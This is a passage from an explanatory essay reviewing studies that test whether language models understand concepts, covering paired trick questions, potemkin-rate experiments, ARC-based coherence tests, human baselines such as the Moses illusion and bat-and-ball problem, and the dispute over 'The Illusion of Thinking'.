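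BrainBench has no human baseline, although Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people. That is doubtful for some types, such as those about common misconceptions in physics and underestimating exponential growth, both well-known human mistakes. Three questions defeated all eight models in every run. Testing those questions on people would help show whether they are very revealing or just badly written.

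In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built SaliTrap, a much larger set of 1,145 requests that rest on something impossible, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests include irrelevant numbers that could lead the model to start calculating. To get one right, a model has to point out the problem instead of carrying out the task. Of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 54.8%, and eight scored below 30%. Models did worse on requests with more irrelevant numbers.

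These percentages do not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept only requests that had fooled a strong model and rewrote the ones that had not. They also had no human sample. Because every request contains a problem, the scores don't measure how often a model would object to a sensible one.

Models often noticed the problem but went ahead anyway, as Kimi K2 did on 42% of the requests. In the most informative part of the study, the researchers returned to these cases for four of the models and asked about the problem directly, without the surrounding task. Each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. That is convincing for these cases, but unsurprising, because the models had already mentioned the problem. The researchers didn't ask the direct questions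 for requests where a model showed no sign of noticing the problem, which made up 29% to 60% of the total, depending on the model.

### Checking that the right answer has the right cause

A model could pass the car wash test by learning to answer "drive" to every question of this kind. To detect this, Li and colleagues ask a second question, in which the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The car isn't needed, so the right answer is to walk. A model that always answers "drive" will get this second question wrong, and one that uses only the distance will answer "walk" both times and get the first wrong. Only a model that accounts for whether the car is needed will get both right.

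The researchers wrote 141 candidate pairs of this sort about everyday situations and had five people judge each version. They kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version and other checks showed that the versions differed only in the intended fact. In one pair, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry. The final set, CORE-100, contains 100 pairs. The rejection of the other 41 shows how easy it is to write a question that is less clear than its author thinks.

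They then measured how much a model's choice changed when the hidden requirement disappeared:

S = P(demanding action | required) − P(demanding action | not required)

The demanding action is the one the requirement calls for, such as driving. A perfect model would have an S of 1. A model that ignores the requirement would have an S of 0, even if it always chose driving and so got every question of the car wash type right. The table shows S in percentage points for four of the ten models and for the people who judged the questions.

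| | Chose the demanding action when required | Chose it when not required | S (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41.0 |
| People | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it ranked only fourth on S because it often acted on requirements that weren't there. Nine of the ten models had a lower S than the people did, though the comparison somewhat favors the people because their own agreement determined which pairs were included in the set.

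These models, current in July 2026, still made the car wash type of mistake. When something had to be brought along, they chose the demanding action 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement. In one question, someone wants new tyres put on their car at a shop across the street. On average, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time.

Li and colleagues also looked more closely at why models recommend walking. For seven models whose weights are public, they could read off the probability of each answer directly, so they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If a model recognised that the car had to be there, the distance should have made no difference. As a comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where the distance should matter. The two sets of results followed roughly the same curve:

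s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Here *s* is the logarithm of P(walk)/P(drive), *d* is the distance, and δ is a roughly constant shift. For the car wash, δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, so the need for the car reduced the odds of "walk" by a factor of at least seven. At short distances, however, the preference for walking was usually stronger than this effect. Six of the seven models switched to "drive" only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

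The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, chose "drive" at every distance, but its preference also varied with distance. It answered correctly because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. In Wunderlich's test, where it had to give a reason, the same model answered "drive" in only one of ten runs. So whether a model appears to succeed can depend on how the tester obtains its answer.

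Paired questions can also test whether a supposed remedy works. Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check whether a request was feasible raised its score considerably, but the instruction might just make the model more cautious about everything. Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models, and the model became reliably better at telling the two versions of a question apart in only one of the 12 combinations, by about 4 points. Asking DeepSeek R1 to imagine that something important was missing raised its rate of choosing the demanding action unnecessarily by 31 points.

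### Altering a familiar problem

Another way to find simple failures is to take a problem the model has probably seen many times and change it so that the answer it learned is wrong. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, did this with school word problems. The researchers changed the names and numbers, which made any memorised answer useless. They also added irrelevant remarks. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect how many he picked, but some models subtracted the five.

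Changing a problem's numbers leaves the usual method intact, so a model that has memorised the method will still succeed. A harder test changes the problem so that the method no longer works. For example, Stokes' law gives the speed at which a small grain sinks in water, which rises with the square of the grain's diameter. The law works for fine silt, but for a sand grain 2 millimetres across it gives about 3.6 metres per second, more than ten times the true speed. Changing silt to coarse sand in a problem would therefore show whether a solver checks that the law applies.

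*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on ordinary problems with one condition changed so that the standard method no longer applied. The researchers worked out in advance the answer a model would give if it used the standard method anyway. Problems that moved outside a method's valid range were the hardest, and the models solved only 42% of them. In the clearest case, seven of the nine combinations of model and settings produced exactly the wrong answer the researchers had predicted. Switching thinking on reduced the difficulty but didn't remove it.

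A failure is far more informative when the tester has predicted the specific wrong answer in advance. An arithmetic slip is unlikely to produce exactly the predicted numbers, so a match is good evidence that the model applied the standard method without checking. Failing these problems counts as a simple failure only for someone who already knows the subject, since a layperson couldn't solve the original versions either.

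### How to write a probe

These studies suggest a procedure that anyone with access to a model can follow. The example here tests whether a model understands what a prime number is.

1. Choose a concept and one of its simplest consequences. A prime number of objects can't be split into several equal groups of more than one, but it can easily be split into unequal ones.

2. Write a question with a cue that points to the wrong answer, and a second version in which the cue points to the right one. Can you divide 13 marbles into two or more groups, with at least two marbles in each? The cue is that 13 is prime, which suggests "no". In the second version, the groups have to be equal.

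3. Write down the correct answers, and the mistake you expect, before you run any model. Without "equal" the answer is yes, since groups of 6 and 7 will do. With "equal" it is no. The expected mistake is to answer "no" to both. It is safest to ask for a plain yes or no and compare it with the key. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a grader and told it about the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions where the requirement did not apply.

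4. Give both versions to people, under the same conditions as the model. Some may take "divide" to mean "divide equally", and if many do, the question needs rewording. If 60 people answer without a single mistake, you can be about 95% confident that the error rate among similar people is below 5%.

5. Run each version many times, in a new conversation each time, and record the exact model, the settings and the full prompt. Ten runs are not many. A model that fails one time in ten will still get ten out of ten about 35% of the time. It also helps to reword the question and to ask directly whether 13 is prime, because a model that doesn't know this can't be misled by it.

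6. Report every question you tried, including those the model got right. If a model slips at random on 1% of easy questions, someone who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Running the failed question again will usually expose such a slip.

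## Do tests of whether answers fit together work better?

To use a simple-failure probe, a tester has to find an easy question that the system gets wrong. In a *coherence test*, the tester instead asks the system to use one concept in several ways and checks whether the answers agree, looking for combinations that no person would give. Mancoridis and colleagues describe such a combination from GPT-4o. The model correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when asked about those words, it correctly said that they didn't rhyme. A person might give any one of these answers, but it is hard to imagine the same person giving all three.

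A contradiction can reveal a mistake even to a tester who doesn't know the right answer. If the machine that calls 121 prime also says that 11 × 11 is 121, at least one of those answers must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because consistent answers can share the same mistake. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables can define, write and judge haiku consistently and still be wrong every time. Most coherence tests therefore compare the answers with a key as well as with each other.

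Suppose a test checks five uses of a concept, and systems that understand the concept get each use right 95% of the time, while other systems do so 60% of the time. One correct answer multiplies the odds that a system understands the concept by about 1.6. If the uses are independent, five correct answers multiply the odds by about 10, because only 8% of systems without understanding would get all five right (0.6⁵). But a failure is weaker evidence against understanding than it would be on a single question, because a system that understands the concept will get at least one of the five wrong 23% of the time. Failing at least one of the five divides the odds by about 4, whereas failing a single question divides them by 8.

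### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each concept. The researchers themselves graded the definitions and marked 94.2% correct. They treated a correct definition as a keystone set, then tested whether the models could use the concept in three ways.

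In the first use, classification, the model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists judged each post. In the second use, generation, the model had to produce an example that met extra conditions. For a literary technique, the example might have to be about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity". In the third, editing, the model changed an example so that it became a valid instance or stopped being one.

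The *potemkin rate* is based on the share of these questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. It averaged 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. Guessing would get half of the two-way classification questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate there to make a rate of 1 equivalent to guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means 27.5% of answers were wrong. They did not double the other two rates, so 0.40 means 40% were wrong.

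The results behind these averages differ greatly between fields. The table gives the share of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models and without the doubling.

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models did worst at generating examples in game theory, where the examples had to meet demanding extra conditions. In one task, the model had to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. Someone who knows what that means could still miscount. In another, the model had to invent a game that shrinks from one given size to another as the players rule out bad strategies. According to the published description, the sizes were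 random numbers from 1 to 9. Unless the researchers filtered them, some requests would have been impossible, because ruling out strategies can't make a game larger. Most of the tasks must have been feasible, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed only 22% of them. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed them all, but that probably doesn't mean it misunderstood all nine concepts.

The high error rate in classifying biases has a different weakness. The correct label was the one that most of the three psychologists chose, so an outvoted psychologist would also have been marked wrong.

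### Would people do better?

A potemkin is by definition a mistake that no person with the same correct answers would make, so the experiments need evidence about people. Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how people do on these tasks, but they give selected examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would be unlikely to make. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, calls the lack of a human baseline regrettable but offers the guess that people would probably not reach a rate of 20–30%. The post appears to halve all three potemkin rates, although the researchers had doubled only the one for classification. The guess is plausible for rhymes, but less so for payoff tables.

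Students can also recite a definition without being able to apply it, so a definition may be a poor keystone set even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis with a stricter keystone set, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. They then counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten more classifications right. The stricter keystone set improved the results only modestly. However, ten correct answers is a high standard, because someone who is right 95% of the time would get all ten right only 60% of the time.

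The models are now old too. A more recent experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, though it tested only whether models can judge definitions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by removing a phrase or replacing some words. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 rejected 96.2% of the false definitions, but it also rejected 83.7% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at telling them apart, accepting 74.6% of the correct definitions and 37.0% of the false ones.

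These results may be weak evidence of how well the models know the terms. The prompt, as printed, gives the definition without the term it defines. If the models saw nothing else, they had to guess which term was being defined. Some of the false versions were also nearly correct. In one, a standby part stays inactive "until a failure occurs", with no mention that the failure is in the primary part, which most readers would assume.

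### Models that contradict themselves

A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether they were instances of the concept. They then counted how often the two answers conflicted, which requires no answer key. They doubled this rate as well.

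The scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. The average was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 on game theory, which is no better than guessing.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins reflect incoherence as well as mistaken ideas. Incoherence fits GPT-4o's results, but it does not explain DeepSeek-R1's well. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only about 2% of cases, yet it misclassified 23.5% of the examples the researchers gave it. It may have had consistent ideas that differed from the answer key, or it may have made up very clear examples, which were easier to judge than Reddit posts.

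### Is the automated figure a lower bound?

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automated procedure that works for any subject. It starts with a question from the benchmark MMLU that the model has answered correctly. The model writes and answers five more questions about the same concept, then writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model grades the answers in a new query, where it should accept its original answers and reject the altered ones. The potemkin rate is twice the share of grades that were not the expected ones, so the average rate of 0.62 means that 31% of the grades were unexpected.

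The researchers call this figure a lower bound. They reason that if a model rejects its own answer, it must have misunderstood the concept either when it answered or when it graded. The procedure misses cases where the model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it, so the true rate should be higher.

This reasoning works only if every unexpected grade comes from misunderstanding the original concept, but a grade can be unexpected for other reasons. The model is told to write questions that test whether someone "truly" understands the concept, with no limit on difficulty, so it could fail its own hard question about a concept it understands fairly well. It could also write an ambiguous question with two defensible answers. When it tries to add a subtle error, it may leave the answer correct, and accepting that answer then counts as a potemkin. The grading prompt also requires the reasoning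 to be completely correct, so a model may reject a right answer because of a careless phrase. The researchers say the questions were generally relevant to the concept, but a relevant question can still be too hard or unclear.

Ordinary mistakes raise the potemkin rate further. If a model makes a mistake 5% of the time when it writes or alters an answer, and 5% of the time when it grades one, exactly one of the two steps will go wrong in 9.5% of cases. That gives a potemkin rate of 0.19 without any misunderstanding.

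The automated rates also rank the models differently from the self-contradiction scores. The model that contradicted itself least, o3-mini, had an automated rate of 0.66. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-highest self-contradiction score but the lowest automated rate, 0.36. If both procedures mainly measured incoherence, their rankings should be more similar. The figure of 0.62 therefore measures how often models disagreed with themselves in this procedure, and the true rate of misunderstanding could be higher or lower.

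### Five uses of one grid rule

Grid puzzles avoid some of these problems, because a program can check the answers and nobody has to grade a verbal definition. In September 2026, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, extended the 400 public training puzzles of the original ARC. For each puzzle, they used one program that creates new examples of the rule and another that works out the correct output for an input. The model sees the usual pairs of grids and has to use the rule in five ways:

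- *Definition*: write a Python program that carries out the rule.
- *Classification*: decide for each of five new pairs whether it follows the rule, with no mistakes.
- *Generation*: make up a new pair that follows the rule.
- *Editing*: repair a pair that breaks the rule.
- *Inversion*: find an input that would produce a given output.

The researchers also wrote 50 new puzzles, which the models could not have seen in training. The table shows the percentage of puzzles on which each model succeeded, over two runs.

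| | Standard ARC puzzle | All five uses | Independence baseline | New puzzle, standard | New puzzle, all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 | 17 | 2 |

The three leading proprietary models solved 84% to 89% of the standard puzzles, but across all five models the share of puzzles with five successful uses was only 21% to 58%. A large drop would occur even if a model only slipped at random, so these results alone don't show that the models failed to grasp many of the rules they had applied correctly. A model that gets each of five uses right 85% of the time, independently, will get all five right only 44% of the time (0.85⁵).

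Beger and colleagues applied this calculation to each model's actual scores. They multiplied the model's success rates for the five uses to get an *independence baseline*, the rate at which it would succeed at all five if success at one use had nothing to do with success at another. Every model scored above this baseline, by 7 to 19 percentage points. Models therefore tend to succeed or fail at the five uses together, at least partly because some puzzles are easier than others.

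The share of puzzles on which a model succeeds at all five uses can't exceed its success rate on the hardest use. It would equal that rate if the model always managed the other uses whenever it managed the hardest one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the hardest use was classification, which sets a ceiling of 75.9%. Its score of 58.2% is about halfway between that ceiling and its independence baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.6%, much closer to its baseline of 30.2% than to its ceiling of 66.8%. Claude's successes were more scattered across the puzzles than Gemini's. This difference did not show up on the standard puzzles, where the two models had almost the same score.

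### What remains after the correction

To find out whether different uses reveal more than repetition does, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five uses. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when they tested each use once, and in 20.2% of trials, averaged over the uses, when they tested a single use five times. The difference of 5.3 points was statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5 points. The difference also depended heavily on the generation task, where GPT-5.4's results varied a lot between attempts. Without that task, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. For this model and these puzzles, repeating the same task would also have turned up most of the failures.

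Beger and colleagues also compared each model's program with its other answers. When the program was correct and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time on the ARC puzzles. They call this direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a wrong answer nearly always has to conflict with a correct program, so the low figure mostly results from how the researchers chose the cases.

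The error rate of models that had written a correct program is more informative. Based on the published counts for the ARC puzzles, these models misjudged 3% (GPT-5.4) to 17% (MiniMax M2.5) of the pairs they had to classify and broke the rule in 7% to 22% of the pairs they made up. These errors are better candidates for potemkins than most of the earlier ones, because a working program is a more demanding keystone than a verbal definition.

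Some of these failures still have an innocent explanation. Each use took place in a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its own program and had to work out the rule again, whereas a person who had just written down the rule would normally remember it. Also, a program counted as correct if it worked on the puzzle's original examples, but several rules may fit those examples. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had a correct program but gave a wrong answer in the inversion task, that answer agreed with its program 73% of the time. In those cases, it may have been consistently applying a reasonable rule that differed from the one the researchers had in mind.

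Results on the new puzzles are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64% of them in the standard form but wrote a correct program for only 25%, so it could not have passed all five uses on more than 25%. The program had to work on many examples, while the standard puzzle requires only one output, which makes writing the program a stricter test. Poor programming was not the main problem, as 93% of the four stronger models' failed programs on these puzzles ran but gave at least one wrong grid. (MiniMax M2.5 often produced programs that didn't run at all.)

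Nobody has measured how well people do on the five uses. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one team member other than its author could solve the standard version. For a fair comparison, many people would also need to answer in words instead of Python. The models mostly ran on low reasoning settings, and more reasoning might well have raised the scores in the table. Claude's score on all five uses of the ARC puzzles fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when the researchers switched its thinking off.

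### Does a model that predicts well have a consistent map?

A coherence test can also work without questions in words. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. A model with a consistent map should treat two routes that end at the same junction alike from then on, because the same turns are possible next, and it should be able to distinguish routes that end at different junctions. The models almost always suggested legal turns, but those trained on efficient routes often failed these two checks.

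The researchers then reconstructed the map that best fitted the models' suggestions. For the models trained on efficient routes, it contained many streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over others. When the researchers forced one of these models to take a detour at about 1% of its turns, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to roughly two-thirds. Models trained on random journeys formed a much more accurate map. A model can therefore learn a consistent map from sequences, but a high score on predicting the next turn is not enough to show that it has.

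In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tried a similar approach with planets. They trained a model to predict orbits in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately, and then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet. According to Newton's law of gravitation, the force is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where *G* is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. If the model had based its predictions on this law, it should have learned to give the forces easily. But its forces were inaccurate, and the formulas that best described them made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

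This is good evidence that the model didn't use Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had no coherent picture of orbits. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them with gravity, and most people would say that Kepler understood orbits. The street map is a clearer case of an incoherent picture, because the researchers tested the model on the same streets it had learned to navigate. Both studies used models trained for a single purpose, so they can't show how often large language models have the same problem.

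### Following the rules of an invented language

Other evidence favours the models. Some critics call language models *stochastic parrots*. The strong form of this claim is that the models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to appear together. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested it with invented languages in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described the rules in English and gave no examples of the correct output. Familiar patterns of text were often a poor guide to the right answer, so a model would have to act on what the instructions meant.

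In one experiment, the researchers put the same list of rare letter pairs into two different prompts. When they gave GPT-4o the list but asked for an ordinary English story, those pairs made up a median of about 0.2% of the letter pairs in its output. When they told it to use the list as the building blocks of a new language, the figure rose to 57%. Seeing the list can't by itself explain the higher figure, since both prompts included it.

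In another test, the models had to add an irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", to each main verb in a sentence. English verbs that appear close together usually have related meanings. When the instructions also specified that the new verb should be unrelated to the main one, all the models chose less closely related verbs.

The hardest task was translation between two invented languages. In the first language, "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so copying an ending changes the tense. The models also had to follow about a dozen other rules. All of them came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, which is a low standard. Qwen3 occasionally got the translation exactly right with thinking switched on.

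A second version of the task used mostly digits and punctuation, and the correct translation shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with thinking had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and two open models, OLMo and Llama, scored 0. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for parts of the prompts and answers and found no sign that the tasks had appeared there.

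Zimmerman and colleagues describe their results as proof that some models can form and use abstractions based on meaning, but they don't claim that the models understand as people do. That is a fair reading, although a model can follow a rule once and still misapply it elsewhere. GPT-4o could follow unfamiliar instructions about letters and verbs in this study, but in the potemkin experiments it often contradicted its own examples of familiar concepts.

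An invented language would also suit a coherence test, because a model could not have learned the answers in training. A tester could ask the model to translate a sentence, find the mistake in a faulty translation and translate a correct one back into the original language. People who had read the same rules could do the same tasks, which would provide the human baseline that the potemkin experiments lacked.

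## What does a simple failure prove?

*GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) analysed GPT-4's answers to 21 reasoning problems and concluded that the model was "utterly incapable of reasoning", despite occasional flashes of brilliance. That conclusion is too strong, because a system that couldn't reason at all would have had no flashes of brilliance. Failures on 21 problems can show that a model reasons unreliably. How much weaker the conclusion should be depends on what else could have caused the failures.

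### People fail easy questions too

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave people 40 questions, half of which contained a similar mistake. They warned participants that some questions had no answer and included an option for saying so. In one experiment, participants still answered the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong 52.6% of the time. The researchers then checked whether participants knew the right names, for example by asking directly who had taken the animals onto the Ark. When they counted only the questions where a participant knew the right name, the rate was still 52%. Students who could earn up to €12 did slightly better, falling for about 8 of the 20 faulty questions, compared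 with 9.6 for students who earned nothing extra.

The Cognitive Reflection Test has three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. In *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, 68.1% of participants gave the tempting answer to this problem, and about a third did so on each of the other two.

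Hints don't always help. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick tried many variants of the bat-and-ball problem, including one with prices a hundred times higher. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) reports that most people still answered $10 after reading a suggestion to consider $5. Another variant stated that the answer was $5 and asked people to enter 5. According to *A Bat and Ball made me Sad*, 23% still got it wrong.

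People also repeat memorised answers to questions that have changed. Woike (2019), in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, gave variants of the bat-and-ball problem to paid online workers, many of whom had seen the original in earlier studies. One variant said that the bat and ball cost $1.10 together, that the bat cost more than the ball, and that the bat cost $1.00, so the correct answer was 10 cents. Yet 13.3% of the workers answered 5 cents, the right answer to the original, and those workers had taken part in far more studies than the ones who answered correctly. When Woike asked for the price of the bat instead of the ball, 56.8% gave a price for the ball. These errors are poor evidence that the workers can't subtract $1.00 from $1.10, but testers who alter familiar problems treat the same behaviour in a model as a sign that it doesn't understand.

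Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, therefore ask researchers to hold people and models to the same standard. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term *anthropofabulation* for the habit of measuring other systems against an inflated picture of human ability. Human errors on a question limit what a model's failure can prove, as they did for the car wash question. Suppose people who know about Noah fail the Moses question half the time, and a model that understands the story would fail as often. One failure can then at most halve the odds that the model understands the story.

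Sher's argument is compatible with these results because it concerns the pattern of errors, not whether they occur. Human errors on these questions follow a clear pattern. The Moses illusion disappears when the question names Nixon, who has nothing to do with the Bible, instead of Moses. Only 3.3% of Woike's participants answered the original bat-and-ball problem with something other than 5 or 10 cents. A model that accepted Nixon, or priced the ball at 40 cents, would be making a mistake that hasty reading doesn't explain in people.

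A tester can measure how similar two patterns of error are. Suppose a model and a typical person each get 80% of a set of easy questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so their results would match on 68%. If the results actually match on 90%, the agreement beyond chance is

(0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

where 1 means that they fail exactly the same questions and 0 means that they overlap no more than chance would produce. A model with a figure near 0 is failing in different places from people, so ordinary human lapses are a poor explanation of its errors.

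This makes a probe harder to write. Sher recommended questions in which familiar associations lead to the wrong answer, but such associations mislead people too. The tester therefore has to show that people resist the association in a given question and the model doesn't. BrainBench and SaliTrap had no human sample, so they couldn't show this.

### When the question demands something else

An *auxiliary demand* is something a test requires besides the ability it measures. Early chatbots often said that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that this error is at least partly a result of their design, because language models work with tokens and don't receive the letters directly. He compares it to people's inability to multiply 347 by 892 instantly, which nobody takes as proof that they don't understand multiplication.

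The token explanation is plausible but needs testing. If tokens are the problem, a model should count correctly when the letters have spaces between them, because each letter then usually gets its own token. Tairan Fu and colleagues found in 2024 that models could generally tell which letters a word contained but struggled mainly when letters occurred more than once, which suggests that counting was part of the problem. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" may therefore reflect weaknesses in both processing tokens and counting, neither of which has much to do with whether a model knows what a strawberry is.

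Tests for people have auxiliary demands too. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* points out that the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is meant to measure whether people check their first impressions, also requires skill with numbers. A person may realise that 10 cents is wrong but still be unable to work out the right price.

An auxiliary demand can make a failure almost worthless as evidence. The earlier illustration assumed that 99% of systems that understand a concept answer an easy question correctly, as do 80% of those that don't. Suppose now that a system must also meet an auxiliary demand, such as reading a diagram, and that it does so with probability *a* whether or not it understands the concept. If it can't meet the demand, it fails. A failure then divides the odds of understanding by

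(1 − 0.80*a*) / (1 − 0.99*a*)

| Chance of meeting the demand | Failure rate with understanding | Failure rate without | A failure divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| 90% | 10.9% | 28% | 2.6 |
| 70% | 30.7% | 44% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 60% | 1.2 |

Even a small auxiliary demand removes most of the evidence that a failure provides. If the demand stops only one system in ten, the factor falls from 20 to 2.6. The value of a pass doesn't change, since 0.99*a* / 0.80*a* is about 1.24 whatever the value of *a*. The tester can recover the lost evidence with a control question that has the same auxiliary demand but doesn't involve the concept. If the model can read the numbers off the diagram but still gets the original question wrong, trouble reading the diagram is no longer a good explanation for the failure.

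In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone uses this distinction to ask when a strange machine error reflects a deep difference from people and when it is superficial. He recommends testing people and machines under the same constraints. For example, an image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, even for a picture that looks like static, while a person can say that it looks like nothing. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people a similarly restricted choice in 2019, most of them picked the machine's label more often than chance.

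People and models can also receive unequal instructions and practice. In "The keys that the man near the cars holds are rusty", "holds" belongs to "man" and "are" belongs to "keys". Earlier researchers had found that language models handled such nested sentences less reliably than people. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed that the people had received instructions and training, while the models had been given only the test sentences. When he put a few examples before each test sentence, large models did better than the people had, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen. His reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people may have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

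Lampinen's result shows how to make this objection well, because he identified what was missing, supplied it, and found that the failure went away. Almost any question requires something besides the concept being tested, so without that check, a defender of a model could blame every failure on some other demand and never have to admit that the model misunderstood anything.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

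In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which set off the best-known argument about auxiliary demands. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In the river crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

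The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models had basic limits in following exact procedures and in generalising to harder cases.

Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, posted a reply he had written with Claude. He later said it began as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its points were important. First, the models had to list every move, and with *n* discs the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Second, some of the river crossing puzzles had no solution. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can't cross without breaking the rules, yet the scoring treated every answer to these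 puzzles as a failure.

Length explains some but not all of the failures. The table assumes about ten tokens per move. Its last column shows how often a model would finish without a mistake if it got each move right 99.8% of the time.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | about 310 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 | 13% |
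| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 | close to 0 |

The Apple researchers allowed up to 64,000 tokens, which is enough for a 10-disc solution but not a 13-disc one, and the models were already failing by 10 discs. Small slips could account for much of the drop between 5 and 10 discs. They would also explain why the written procedure didn't help, since someone who knows what to do can still lose their place in a thousand moves, and a person working with a pencil would probably make a mistake somewhere too.

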